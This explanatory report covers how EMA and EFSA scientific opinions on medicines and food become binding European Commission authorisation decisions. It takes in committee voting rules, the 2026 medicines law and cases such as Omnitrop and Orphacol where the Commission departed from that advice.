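# Scientific opinions and authorisation decisions in the EU: medicines, food and the AI Office

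## Who decides whether a medicine or food product may be sold in the EU?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether companies may sell new medicines and many food ingredients in the EU, after scientists at two EU agencies assess them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in food and animal feed. Each agency delivers a scientific opinion, a formal expert conclusion that does not itself permit or ban a product. Committees of member-state representatives vote on the Commission's draft before it adopts the authorisation decision, the binding act that allows the product on the EU market or refuses it. Permanand and Vos, in *EU regulatory agencies and health protection*, note that both agencies have a reputation for being strong because they analyse risks and issue recommendations in sensitive fields,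 although neither takes legally binding decisions.

The Commission can therefore depart from the experts' advice. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, with help from outside experts. It can also depart from their advice, so the longer record in medicines and food is relevant to its work.

### Who does what for a medicine

In May 2026 the EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) recommended a pill form of the obesity drug Wegovy. According to Pharmacally's *CHMP May 2026 Roundup* (2026), it was the first oral GLP-1 drug for obesity in the EU. The manufacturer still needed a decision from the Commission before it could sell the pill there.

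The CHMP adopts the EMA's opinions on human medicines. Most of its members come from national medicines regulators, though they sit in a personal capacity. Two members, the rapporteurs, prepare the draft opinion with support from staff at their home agencies. *Supranational regulatory agencies between independence and control* (Gehring and Krapohl, 2007) explains that this support matters because an average application ran to some 250,000 pages. The European Parliament once pressed for a committee of independent scientists, who would have had no such staff to read the file.

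The committee judges a medicine's quality, safety and efficacy. Neither it nor the Commission has a say over the price, because the member states kept control of drug prices and of what their health systems pay for. An authorisation allows the Wegovy pill to be sold throughout the EU but does not oblige any health service to buy it.

The Commission formally adopts the authorisation decision, but it does not redo the scientific assessment. Gehring and Krapohl write that if the Commission has scientific doubts about an opinion, it must send the matter back to the EMA and may not amend the opinion itself. A standing committee of member-state representatives votes on the Commission's draft decision by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states (at least 15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU population. A qualified majority against a draft can block it.

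This central route is compulsory for products such as biotechnology drugs and medicines for rare diseases. A company with a more conventional product can instead obtain a licence from one national regulator and ask others to recognise it.

Under a new medicines law, EMA will still supply opinions and the Commission will still grant authorisations, according to the final compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026). EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European paediatric research body, reports that the law, Regulation 2026/2648, appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026 and enters into force on 23 December, with most of the reform applying from December 2028. The CHMP alone prepares the opinions on human medicines. The committee structure around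 it will change more than its role, since EMA plans to go from five scientific committees for human medicines to two, the CHMP and a drug safety committee.

### Who does what for a food additive

If a company wants to put a new sweetener in soft drinks, EFSA carries out the risk assessment, a scientific estimate of how likely and how serious any harm is. *The REFIT Evaluation of the General Food Law* (2018), the European Commission's official review of EU food law, divides risk assessment into four steps. EFSA's experts would ask what harm the sweetener can do (hazard identification) and how that harm varies with the dose (hazard characterisation). They would then estimate how much sweetener people are likely to consume (exposure assessment) and combine the answers into a judgement of the risk (risk characterisation).

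The Commission is responsible for most of the risk management, which means deciding what to do about a risk. It must take EFSA's opinion into account, but it may also weigh what the law calls other legitimate factors. This open-ended list includes societal, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental considerations, as well as whether inspectors could enforce a rule. A finding that the sweetener is safe at normal doses therefore does not settle whether it goes on sale. Where the evidence points to a possible harm but scientific uncertainty persists, the Commission may also adopt provisional measures under the precautionary principle. These must be proportionate, and the Commission must review them when new evidence arrives.

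As with medicines, the member states have a committee for food, the Standing Committee on Plants, Animals, Food and Feed, which covers the entire food chain. The Council, where national ministers sit, and the European Parliament also act as risk managers for some food measures. The Commission, the member states and the Parliament can ask EFSA for an opinion, and the agency can also take up a question on its own initiative. It cannot authorise the sweetener, ban it or attach binding conditions to its use.

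### Medicines: regulators who would not trust each other

The medicines agency was created after European governments tried and failed to manage without one. They tightened their medicines laws after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in the 1950s, and in 1965 the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the EU, adopted its first medicines directive. The directive set common criteria for approval, but each country still ran its own approvals, so a company that wanted to sell across the common market had to apply to each country's regulator separately.

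In 1975 the Community tried mutual recognition, under which regulators would accept an approval that another country had given. *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* (Majone, 2000) explains that a company with one national approval could ask five other countries to recognise it, and their regulators had 120 days to approve or object. If any of them objected, the file went to a joint committee, the forerunner of the CHMP. The committee had 60 days to give its opinion, but the regulator that had objected could overrule it.

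Decisions took far longer than the directive prescribed, and national regulators treated neither each other's approvals nor the committee's opinions as binding. In 1983 the Community cut the minimum number of countries from five to two. Companies then filed more applications, but regulators kept objecting to one another almost routinely, and many firms preferred to deal with each country separately.

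The regulators' frequent objections have more than one possible explanation. Governments usually cited public health. Permanand and Vos report a general acknowledgement that the real aim was to protect domestic drug makers or to avoid reimbursing imported products. Gehring and Krapohl offer a less cynical explanation. Each government was responsible for the safety of drugs sold in its own country, so it had reason to rely on its own regulator, but while all of them did so, none could benefit from a common market. Both motives probably played a part, and setting new deadlines would not have changed either.

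Concern about the competitiveness of European drug companies eventually led the Commission to propose a European agency. Council Regulation 2309/93 of 22 July 1993 established the agency, which opened in 1995, and a central procedure that was compulsory for biotechnology products. Under this procedure, a company applied once and received one decision for all member states. Individual governments lost their vetoes under the procedure but kept their place on the standing committee.

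The new system had a commercial purpose, and Gehring and Krapohl state that it served the single market more than any European health policy. They also give a reason for keeping the scientific work at some distance from politicians, who can face intense pressure to approve a particular product because its producer may depend on it and patients may be waiting for it. Over the long run, both producers and patients do better under strict and predictable standards. Governments that hand the evaluation to a separate body limit in advance their own ability to give in to this pressure.

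### Food: science too close to politics

From 1969 the Commission consulted a committee of member-state representatives on food, and from 1974 it also consulted a scientific committee. Permanand and Vos find that both the Commission and the national governments were content with this arrangement until the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", in the 1990s.

BSE passed from cattle to people as variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. The European Commission counts 175 reported cases in the United Kingdom and 49 elsewhere between October 1996 and March 2011. The EU banned exports of British beef for almost ten years, and the measures against the disease cost the EU budget an estimated €6.9 billion net between 1996 and 2006.

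In 1997 the Medina Ortega report, from a European Parliament inquiry into BSE, criticised an unclear and unbalanced relationship between scientific opinions and political decisions. National governments had read the scientists' warnings selectively, and scientists who thought the precautions inadequate had met obstacles. British interests had dominated the veterinary committee that advised on BSE and had played down the danger to humans. The Commission later concluded that public health concerns had carried too little weight because scientific advice was not independent of risk management.

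In 1997 the Commission made a first, modest reform by reorganising its advisers into eight scientific committees, five of them for food and agriculture, under its consumer protection department. The committees produced 256 opinions between June 1997 and January 2000 with a support staff of about 40. But they still worked under the Commission, had no budget of their own and could not choose their own questions. In 1999 contaminated fat in animal feed spread dioxin through Belgian meat and eggs, and it took about six months to trace the businesses and products involved.

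The General Food Law, Regulation 178/2002, then established EFSA as an autonomous agency and wrote the separation of risk assessment from risk management into EU law. Majone records that a co-chairman of Unilever wanted a powerful regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Majone himself complained that the authority being discussed at the time would have no regulatory powers. His complaint has some force. Separation shields scientists from political pressure, which BSE had shown was necessary, but it does not make politicians follow their advice.

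### The Meroni doctrine

Neither the 1993 regulation nor the General Food Law allowed an agency to authorise products itself, partly because of the 1958 judgment in *Meroni v High Authority*. In that case, the European Court of Justice ruled on delegation by the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. Under the resulting Meroni doctrine, an EU institution may delegate narrowly defined executive tasks to a body that the treaties do not mention, provided it keeps control over them. It may not delegate discretionary power, meaning the freedom to choose between competing aims.

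The doctrine rests on the structure of the treaties. The Treaty of Rome listed the European institutions and required each to act within the powers the treaty gave it. Some lawyers inferred that only a treaty change could create a truly independent agency. Majone observes that *Meroni* loosened this reading slightly by allowing some delegation, though under severe limits.

Approving a medicine requires the kind of choice that the doctrine restricts. As Gehring and Krapohl point out, a more effective drug will generally have more side effects, and there is often more than one reasonable way to weigh the two. The decision on the sweetener leaves even more room for choice, because it may also involve economic or ethical considerations. The Commission can ask an agency for as detailed an opinion as it likes, but on this reading of the law it must make the final choice itself. It also answers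 for that choice in court, because an authorisation is legally an act of the Commission, not the EMA.

How much the *Meroni* doctrine explains is disputed. Majone considered it "totally out of step" with modern regulation and already overruled in practice, citing the spread of new agencies as evidence. But he conceded that none of them had received formal independence, which is what one would expect if the doctrine still had force. The doctrine does allow agencies to make some decisions. The Community Plant Variety Office, for example, grants EU-wide property rights in new plant varieties. When the Commission later proposed removing the member-state committee from the last stage of medicines approval, the governments refused and accepted only a looser voting rule. Even without *Meroni*, they might well have kept the final decision from the agencies for political reasons.

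### Four kinds of divergence

Because the opinion and the decision are separate acts, they can come apart. Divergence means any gap between an agency's opinion and the outcome, and it takes four forms:

- a reversed result, as when the CHMP recommends the Wegovy pill and the Commission refuses it, or when EFSA finds the sweetener unsafe and the Commission allows it;
- changed conditions, as when the Commission authorises the sweetener but sets a lower maximum dose than EFSA considered safe, or approves the pill for a narrower group of patients than the CHMP advised;
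- an opinion sent back, as when the Commission asks the agency to look again before it decides;
- a decision never taken, as when the opinion arrives and the Commission neither authorises the product nor refuses it.

An opinion that the Commission sends back counts even if the agency repeats its advice and the Commission then accepts it, because the original opinion did not settle the matter. A tally of reversed results alone would miss these cases, as well as those in which the Commission never took a decision. Cases without a decision are also harder to find, because there is no act to look up and a product still waiting for a decision can look much the same as one the Commission has quietly dropped.

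## How does a scientific opinion become a binding decision?

The formal timetable for a new medicine is 277 days from a valid application to an authorisation decision: 210 for the EMA's assessment and 67 for everything after it. Food has no single timetable. The European Commission counted 29 food laws that build on the General Food Law, and a sweetener, a genetically modified maize, a health claim on a yoghurt and a weedkiller each fall under a different one. On every route, the outcome can diverge from the scientific opinion at several steps.

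### From application to opinion at the EMA

Regulation 726/2004, which replaced the 1993 law, still governs the central procedure. A company with a new obesity pill sends one application to the EMA, which checks that the file is complete before the 210-day assessment begins. The CHMP's two rapporteurs then assess it with their own teams. The committee also handles disputes over medicines that countries have licensed on different terms. The chair appoints the rapporteurs for these disputes and tries to find the best available expertise, according to EMA's *Questions & answers on Article 30 referral procedures* (2026).

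Under the EMA's standard timetable for new medicines, the rapporteurs circulate their reports by day 80, and by day 120 the committee sends the company a single list of questions. The clock then stops until the company answers, which may take months, so a 210-day assessment often takes more than a year. The committee can also ask an official laboratory to test the product or have inspectors visit the factory. Once the clock restarts, the rapporteurs write a joint report, and the committee may question the company in person before voting.

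The CHMP adopts its opinions at monthly meetings, which usually run from Monday to Thursday, and EMA publishes a short summary of each opinion that Friday. Members try to reach a consensus. If they fail, the majority's position becomes the opinion, and the agency annexes the dissenters' positions to its assessment report. The Commission therefore receives one opinion to follow or depart from, but can also see how divided the members were.

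A positive opinion comes with most of the text of the eventual decision. The CHMP attaches the summary of product characteristics (the official prescribing information for doctors), the label, the patient leaflet, any limits on supply or use, and requirements for any further studies by the company. If the committee favours the obesity pill only for adults above a certain weight, the attached documents already contain that restriction. A draft decision to authorise the pill must include these documents or refer to them, so the Commission would have to rewrite the scientists' text to change the conditions.

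A company that disagrees with the opinion can ask the CHMP to re-examine it. It has 15 days to make the request and 60 days from receiving the opinion to set out its grounds. The committee appoints a different rapporteur and has 60 days to reach a final opinion. It considers only the points the company raised and only data that existed when it first voted, so a company with results from a new trial has to apply again. Most requests concern refusals, though EMA notes that some companies challenge a positive opinion because they object to part of it.

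If the CHMP reverses its opinion before the Commission has made a decision, the reversal does not count as a disagreement between them. Only the CHMP's final opinion is compared with the Commission's decision.

Some opinions never lead to a decision because the company withdraws its application. Under the current rules, it can do so even after the CHMP has voted, as long as the Commission has not yet decided. A company facing a refusal may prefer to withdraw, and the EMA then publishes its withdrawal letter and the latest assessment report. A careful count has to separate these cases from the decisions never taken that the previous section described, because the company ended the process, not the Commission.

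### The 67 days after the opinion

The 67 days are the sum of several shorter limits. The EMA has 15 days to send the final opinion to the Commission, the member states and the company. The Commission has 15 days to prepare a draft decision, and another 15 to adopt the final one after the standing committee has voted. That leaves 22 days for the committee. In 15 days the Commission's staff can check that a file is in order, but they could not repeat an assessment that took the EMA 210 days.

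The law also narrows what the Commission may consider. According to a recital (an introductory paragraph setting out a law's purpose) to Regulation 726/2004, decisions rest on quality, safety and efficacy "to the exclusion of economic and other considerations". Quality concerns whether the factory can make every batch to the same standard. Safety concerns the harm the medicine may do, and efficacy concerns whether it works for the condition on the label. Regulators combine safety and efficacy in a benefit-risk balance, and an unfavourable balance is a ground for refusal.

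Under this test, the Commission could not refuse the obesity pill on the grounds that health services would struggle to pay for it or that ministers would prefer people to lose weight by other means. It could in principle weigh the pill's benefits and risks differently from the CHMP, since the balance involves judgement. But if its draft decision differs from the opinion, it must give "a detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences". Before the vote, it sends the draft to the member states and to the company, which has the most reason to challenge the explanation.

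Under Regulation 726/2004, the Commission can also send an opinion back to the EMA if a member state raises an important new scientific or technical question that the opinion did not address. The decision stage starts again once the EMA has considered the question and replied. The Commission returned the EMA's opinion on the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi in this way.

Member states usually deal with a draft medicines decision by written procedure, without meeting. A government that neither objects nor explicitly abstains before the deadline counts as agreeing. Under the general rules for EU committees, any member state can end a written procedure and have the chair call a meeting, but under medicines law only the chair, a Commission official, can do this. A government that wants to stop the obesity pill must therefore object and persuade others to do the same, while one with no strong view helps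 the draft through by not replying.

### A sweetener's route through EFSA

A company with a new sweetener applies to the Commission, not to EFSA. Regulation 1331/2008 sets a common procedure for food additives, enzymes and flavourings, under which the Commission asks EFSA for an opinion and EFSA has nine months to give it. The company is seeking an entry on the EU's list of permitted additives. The entry specifies the foods in which manufacturers may use the sweetener and the maximum amount in each. Once the sweetener is listed, any manufacturer that meets the conditions can generally use it.

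As EFSA's *Working practices* explains, the agency first checks that the application is complete and then assigns the question to one of its scientific panels. A working group, typically made up of panel members and outside specialists, examines the data and writes a draft. If the group needs more information from the company, EFSA pauses the deadline, as the EMA does. The agency often invites public comment on a draft. The panel then adopts the opinion by majority and records any minority view. If the majority does not support the draft, the working group must revise it for a later meeting.

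The opinion then appears in the *EFSA Journal*, normally well before the member states vote, so campaigners, companies and governments can argue over EFSA's reasoning while the decision is still open. For medicines, the EMA publishes its full assessment report only about two weeks after the Commission has decided. Until then, the public has only a summary.

For many additives EFSA sets an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk. If it set 5 milligrams of the sweetener per kilogram of body weight, a person weighing 60 kilograms could consume 300 milligrams a day. That person could reach the acceptable intake with one litre of soft drink if the permitted maximum were 300 milligrams per litre, or with two litres if it were 150. EFSA can estimate how many people would exceed the intake under the uses the company proposes, but several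 sets of limits on the sweetener's use might keep nearly everyone below it. The Commission has to choose one of them, so the opinion leaves part of the decision open even when nobody disputes the science.

Within nine months of EFSA's opinion, the Commission must put a draft regulation to the standing committee. Besides being safe, the additive must meet a reasonable technological need that manufacturers could not satisfy by other practical means, and its use must not mislead consumers. A sweetener must also serve a particular purpose, such as replacing sugar to make lower-calorie food. The Commission may also consider "other legitimate factors". If manufacturers do not need a sweetener, the Commission could keep it off the list even though EFSA considers it safe. There is no equivalent reason for refusing a medicine.

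Additives follow an older voting procedure, the regulatory procedure with scrutiny, which gives the European Parliament and the Council a veto that they do not have over individual medicines. If the standing committee supports the draft by a qualified majority, Parliament and the Council have two months to oppose it, and only on limited grounds, such as that the Commission has exceeded its powers. If the committee does not support the draft, it goes to the ministers in the Council, who can stop it by a qualified majority. If they do not, Parliament can still oppose it.

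### Genetically modified food, health claims and pesticides

An application for genetically modified maize goes to a national authority, which passes it to EFSA. EFSA assesses whether the maize could harm people, animals or the environment, and under Regulation 1829/2003 it aims to give its opinion within six months. A favourable opinion includes proposed labelling and, where relevant, a plan for monitoring the product after it goes on sale. This makes it more similar to a CHMP opinion than EFSA's opinions on additives are. The public then has 30 days to send comments to the Commission.

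The Commission has three months from receiving the opinion to submit a draft decision. It must take into account the opinion, relevant EU law and other legitimate factors. The regulation does not rank these or specify how strong a non-scientific reason must be to outweigh a favourable opinion. An authorisation lasts ten years, after which the company must seek renewal, so the Commission and the member states must decide again on a product that is already on the market.

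For a health claim, such as that a yoghurt improves digestion, EFSA examines whether the evidence shows the claimed effect, not whether the product is safe. Regulation 1924/2006 gives the agency five months for its opinion and the Commission two months to submit its draft. The Commission may again weigh other legitimate factors, such as whether a true claim would encourage people to eat something unhealthy. Parliament and the Council apply the same kind of scrutiny to health claims that the Commission adds to the EU list as they do to additives.

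The EU approves a pesticide's active substance, the ingredient that kills the weed or insect, and national authorities then license the products that contain it. Under Regulation 1107/2009, the application to approve a substance goes to one member state, the rapporteur, which has 12 months to write a draft assessment. EFSA invites comments on the draft for 60 days, organises a review by experts from other countries and has 120 days from the close of comments to reach its conclusion. The Commission then has six months to produce its own review report and a draft regulation.

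Under the pesticides regulation, the Commission has wide discretion and may consider other legitimate factors and the precautionary principle. But the regulation also rules out substances with certain hazards. For instance, the Commission normally cannot approve a substance classified as a known or presumed human carcinogen unless people's exposure to it would be negligible. In these cases the scientific classification largely settles the outcome, much as an unfavourable benefit-risk balance does for a medicine.

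### The duty to explain a departure

Three of the four food regulations require the Commission to explain a draft that departs from EFSA's opinion. For genetically modified food and for health claims, it must "provide an explanation for the differences". For additives, it must "explain the reasons for its decision". Only the medicines regulation requires a detailed explanation. The fourth food regulation, on pesticides, has no equivalent requirement in its rules on approval, although the EU treaties require reasons for every binding legal act.

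The one-word difference probably matters less than the form of the opinion. A CHMP opinion contains the conditions of use, so any change the Commission makes to them is a visible departure that it must explain. An opinion that a sweetener is safe up to a certain intake leaves the Commission to set the limits for each food. If it sets stricter limits than safety requires, it can argue that its draft is consistent with the opinion and there is no difference to explain. The same kind of change may therefore come with a written explanation for a medicine but not for a food.

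All of these duties also apply to a draft. If the Commission never submits one, it has nothing to attach an explanation to, and the applicant may learn little about why its application has stalled. A company can ask the EU courts to rule that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act, but that means suing the institution whose approval it needs.

| Product | Who receives the application | Content of the opinion | What the Commission may weigh | Main deadlines |
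|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | EMA | Whether benefits outweigh risks, with prescribing information and conditions attached | Quality, safety and efficacy | Opinion in 210 days; decision 67 days later |
| Food additive | The Commission | Whether the proposed uses are safe, often with an acceptable daily intake | Safety, technological need, risk of misleading consumers, other legitimate factors | Opinion in 9 months; draft within 9 more |
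| Genetically modified food | A national authority, which passes it to EFSA | Whether the product is safe for people, animals and the environment, with proposed labelling | EFSA's opinion, EU law, other legitimate factors | Opinion in 6 months (a target); draft within 3 more |
| Health claim | A national authority, which passes it to EFSA | Whether the evidence supports the claimed effect | EFSA's opinion, EU law, other legitimate factors | Opinion in 5 months; draft within 2 more |
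| Pesticide substance | The rapporteur member state | Whether the substance can meet the approval criteria | The review report, the precautionary principle, other legitimate factors, subject to fixed hazard rules | National draft in 12 months; EFSA conclusion 120 days after comments close; Commission draft within 6 more months |

The deadlines in the table exclude the time applicants take to supply missing data. The last deadline for a medicine is for the decision itself, while for a food product it is for a draft, which may still fail in the vote.

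### How the committees vote

Decisions on medicines, genetically modified foods and pesticides follow the examination procedure in Regulation 182/2011, the general law on how member states supervise the Commission when it implements EU legislation. A Commission official chairs the committee but does not vote. The Commission must adopt the draft if a qualified majority supports it, and cannot adopt it if a qualified majority opposes it. After a rejection, the Commission can bring an amended draft back to the same committee within two months, take the original to the appeal committee within one month, or drop the matter.

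Because opponents need the same large majority as supporters, many votes end without approval or rejection. The law calls this outcome "no opinion", which refers to the governments' vote, not the scientific opinion. The Commission may normally adopt a draft after such a vote, except when the draft concerns the protection of human, animal or plant health, when a simple majority of member states opposes it, or when the underlying law forbids it. These exceptions apply to most of the decisions discussed here, so a deadlock over a medicine, a genetically modified food or a pesticide stops the Commission at this first stage.

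The Commission can then turn to the appeal committee, where the same 27 governments vote under the same majority rule, usually through more senior representatives. The committee normally meets two to six weeks after the referral. Its members can propose changes to the draft, and the chair is supposed to look for a solution with wide support. A qualified majority for or against the draft again binds the Commission. If the appeal committee also delivers no opinion, the Commission may adopt the draft, and the exception for health no longer applies. The Commission has repeatedly had to decide alone in this way after deadlocked votes on genetically modified crops.

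Two emergency rules let the Commission act sooner. It may adopt a draft measure without the committee's support where delay would seriously disrupt agricultural markets or endanger the EU's financial interests, but it must submit the measure to the appeal committee at once and repeal it if that committee votes against it. Some laws also allow urgent measures that take effect before any vote. The Commission must put these to the committee within 14 days, and they generally last no more than six months. Neither rule is meant for the ordinary approval of a new product.

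Parliament has a much weaker role in this procedure than it has for additives. It can tell the Commission that a draft exceeds the powers in the underlying law. The Commission must then review the draft, but may still go ahead if it tells Parliament why.

### The arithmetic of a deadlock

Suppose the Commission proposes to authorise a genetically modified maize that EFSA considers safe, and the governments vote as follows. The figures are invented.

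| Vote | Member states | Share of states | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 12 | 44% | 40% |
| Against | 10 | 37% | 33% |
| Abstain | 5 | 19% | 27% |

Neither the supporters nor the opponents reach either threshold, 55% of the states or 65% of the population. The vote therefore produces no opinion, and the Commission has to amend the draft, take it to the appeal committee or drop it. If every government votes on appeal as it did before, the Commission may authorise the maize with the support of governments representing two-fifths of the population.

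The five abstaining governments could secure the maize's authorisation but could not block it. If all five voted for it, 17 states (63%) with 67% of the population would support it, and the Commission would have to authorise it. If all five voted against, the 15 states opposed (56%) would be enough, but their 60% share of the population would not. The appeal committee would still have no opinion, and the Commission could authorise a product that most governments had voted to refuse, because a simple majority against a draft is an obstacle only in the first committee.

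An abstention does not count towards a qualified majority for or against a draft. Four or more governments that together represent more than 35% of the EU's population can prevent a qualified majority in favour without agreeing on an alternative or publicly opposing the product. A minister whose voters dislike genetically modified food, but whose farmers import it for feed, can abstain and leave the Commission to take the blame for the outcome.

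The same attitudes could have produced a different result under the written procedure usually used for medicines. If the five governments had not replied, the rules would have counted them as agreeing, and the draft would have passed with 17 states and 67% of the population. Explicit abstentions would still have blocked it. The voting thresholds for medicines and genetically modified food are identical, so any difference in how often they deadlock must come from how governments vote and, in part, from what happens when they do not reply.

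### What the new medicines law changes

The revision of EU medicines law is complete, but most of it does not yet apply. The Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) in April of that year, and Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 11 December 2025, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. EU governments had adopted the package by 28 September 2026, when The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026) reported the Council's announcement. EPTRI dates Parliament's final approval to 25 November. The law has now been published, and the procedure described above will apply for about two more years.

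The most visible change is the shorter timetable. According to DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by the Commission's health department, the CHMP's time for a standard assessment falls from 210 days to 180, and an accelerated assessment takes 150. Under the final compromise text from the Council of the European Union, the agency has 12 days instead of 15 to send its opinion, and the Commission has 12 instead of 15 for each of its steps. If the standing committee kept its 22 days, the stage after the opinion would shrink from 67 days to 58. The committee may well move faster, since the text requires it to adapt its rules so that medicines reach patients quickly.

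The EMA will also be able to deal with weak applications earlier. If the CHMP finds within 90 days that the data are too poor or immature, the agency can suspend the assessment and set the company a deadline to fix the application. If the company doesn't do so in time, the application ends without an opinion. For some promising medicines, the agency may review parts of the data as they become ready, before the company submits a full application. Both changes should reduce the number of weak applications that reach a vote, which could raise the share of positive opinions even if the committee's standards stay the same.

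The Council of the European Union's text keeps the duty to explain a departure from an opinion in the same words, but adds a general power for the Commission to return an opinion to the agency "in duly justified cases", without waiting for a member state to raise a new question. The text does not define such cases, and the article sets no deadline for the agency's reply. This power gives the Commission a clearer legal basis for hesitating over an opinion that it does not want to reject. The Commission may therefore return opinions more often, although it will still have to justify each return.

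Once the CHMP has given its opinion, an applicant will no longer be able to withdraw on its own initiative. Negative opinions that would now disappear from the record through a late withdrawal should instead lead to a formal refusal, and the authorities must publish the reasons. Researchers will then find it easier to compare opinions with decisions, though they will have to allow for the change when they compare new figures with old ones.

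The legal test widens slightly, as regulators will be able to refuse a medicine because the company has not properly assessed or addressed its environmental risks, such as residues that reach rivers. They may still authorise it if the company can justify the gap and agrees to carry out further studies or reduce the risk. The CHMP will judge these risks as part of its scientific assessment, so the Commission still won't have anything like the open list of factors it can consider for food.

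The CHMP will also include new representatives of patients and healthcare professionals, whom the Commission will select after a public call for candidates. Most members will still come from national regulators, so the Commission will not gain control of the committee's votes, but it will choose some of the people who write the opinions it uses to make its decisions.

If an application is still pending when the new law starts to apply, the old rules will govern the Commission's decision on it. The old and new procedures are likely to run side by side through 2029, because the clock stops whenever a company has questions to answer.

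## How often has the Commission departed from the EMA's advice on medicines?

The Commission has departed from the EMA's advice at least eight times since the agency opened in 1995, in cases involving seven medicines or groups of medicines. The agency's scientists adopted well over a thousand opinions in that period. The Commission has only twice refused a medicine that they recommended. In most of the other cases, it sent their advice back for them to reconsider.

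The Commission has departed from the EMA's advice at least eight times, but the total may be higher because nobody appears to have published a complete count. Academics and industry consultants each overlooked at least one case when they concluded that the Commission always follows the advice.

### The count for the agency's first years

Gehring and Krapohl made the earliest count. They report, based on a Commission review, that none of the draft decisions the Commission submitted up to May 2001 deviated from the scientific committee's opinion. They knew of no later deviation when they published in 2007.

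They also counted how the member states voted on 262 authorisation decisions. Of these, 253 passed by written procedure and nine in meetings. Four of those nine passed unanimously and five by qualified majority. The standing committee rejected no drafts, and none went to the ministers in the Council, who dealt with blocked drafts at the time.

The agency's scientists disagreed with one another more often than governments did. Of 242 opinions that the agency published between 1995 and the end of 2002, the committee adopted 23, or almost 10%, by majority vote. Governments openly divided over only about 2% of the decisions. The Commission and the governments could easily have cited a split among the scientists as a reason to depart from the advice, but they did not.

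### Omnitrop: a refusal that went unnoticed

On 26 June 2003 the CHMP's predecessor recommended Omnitrop, a growth hormone for children, according to the EMA's (then EMEA's) *Committee for Proprietary Medicinal Products Summary of Opinion for Omnitrop* (2003). The Commission refused it that November. BioCentury's *EC rejects generic hGH* (2004) reported that neither the Commission nor the manufacturer, Sandoz, announced the refusal, which became public only when the Commission released a document in March 2004. Gehring and Krapohl's statement that they knew of no deviation after May 2001 was therefore already out of date when they made it.

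Omnitrop was a biosimilar, a close copy of an existing biological medicine. Sandoz applied under rules for substances with a long record of medical use, and the Commission held that a biosimilar did not qualify. Citeline's *Omnitrope Hiccup* (2004) attributed the refusal to a misunderstanding over the legal basis of the application, not to reluctance to approve biosimilars. Later events support that reading. BioWorld reported that a legal pathway was then agreed, and Sandoz applied again under the name Omnitrope. In January 2006 the product received the first positive opinion for a biosimilar (European Medicines Agency, 2006), and the Commission authorised it that April.

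### Later counts

*Every Day Counts* (Jansen, Steele and Amesz, 2021) compared opinions, draft decisions, committee votes and final decisions from 2011 to 2020 and concluded that all of them had aligned. Jansen, Steele and Amesz worked for the consultancy Vintura, and the cancer-drug platform of EFPIA, the European drug industry federation, paid for the study. It was meant to show how the EU could shorten the 67 days between opinion and decision, and the finding of complete agreement supported that case.

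The study lists 37 medicines with a negative final opinion and 39 with a refusal. Most of the mismatch comes from Vynfinit, Neocepri and Folcepri, three products meant to be used together, which the CHMP recommended in 2014 before a clinical trial of them was stopped. Jansen and colleagues count them as refusals, but the EMA recorded that the company withdrew all three applications before the Commission decided. If the EMA is right, the Commission did not depart from the CHMP's advice on these products.

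More seriously, the study omits Orphacol, a liver medicine that the Commission refused in 2012 against the CHMP's advice. The study covers only new molecular entities (medicines with a new active ingredient), and Orphacol's ingredient was an old one. But that can't fully explain the omission, because the list of refusals includes Sumatriptan Galpharm and Cabazitaxel Teva, both versions of older drugs.

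Jansen and colleagues did not count Glybera, a gene therapy, as a departure because they compared the Commission's decision with the CHMP's final opinion. By then, the CHMP had changed its advice after the Commission sent back an earlier opinion.

Official statistics on the standing committee offer a partial check. The figures below come from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2021) for 2020, and from two papers circulated by the Council of the European Union, one for 2022 and the other (2025) for 2024.

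| Year | Meetings | Written procedures | Votes in favour of the draft | Votes against | No opinion | Acts adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 402 | 315 | 0 | 0 | 359 |
| 2022 | 2 | 429 | 318 | 0 | 0 | 431 |
| 2024 | 3 | 415 | 415 | 0 | 0 | 415 |

The columns do not match exactly, partly because the Commission sometimes adopts a decision the year after the vote. The figures cover changes to existing authorisations as well as new medicines. Above all, they measure whether governments supported the Commission, not whether the Commission followed the EMA. If the Commission departed from an opinion and the governments agreed, the vote would still count as one in favour.

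According to Jansen and colleagues, the standing committee meets in person when a draft differs from the CHMP's opinion. It held one to three meetings a year, so a large number of unreported departures is unlikely, although one meeting can deal with several drafts.

### Orphacol: the Commission refuses and loses in court

Orphacol contains cholic acid, which treats rare inherited liver disorders that can be fatal unless a child is treated properly in the first weeks or months of life. The main alternative is a liver transplant. When the French company CTRS applied for an EU authorisation on 30 October 2009, doctors had diagnosed only 90 patients.

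French hospital pharmacies had prepared cholic acid for individual patients since 1993. EU law allows a company to submit published literature instead of its own trials if a substance has been in well-established medical use in the EU for at least ten years, with recognised efficacy and acceptable safety. CTRS relied on this rule and also argued that complete data were impossible to obtain for such a rare condition.

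The CHMP recommended authorising Orphacol in December 2010 and, after the Commission asked it to reconsider, did so again in April 2011. Both opinions were unanimous, according to *Who's Really in Charge of European Drug Registration?* (2013), an anonymous column in Pharmaceutical Executive. The Commission nevertheless drafted a refusal in July. Member state governments voted against the refusal in the standing committee in October and in the appeal committee in November.

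That should have ended the attempt to refuse the drug, but the Commission still did not authorise it. In December the health commissioner, John Dalli, told CTRS that Orphacol did not meet the criteria. The company sued in January 2012, and France, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic joined the case on its side.

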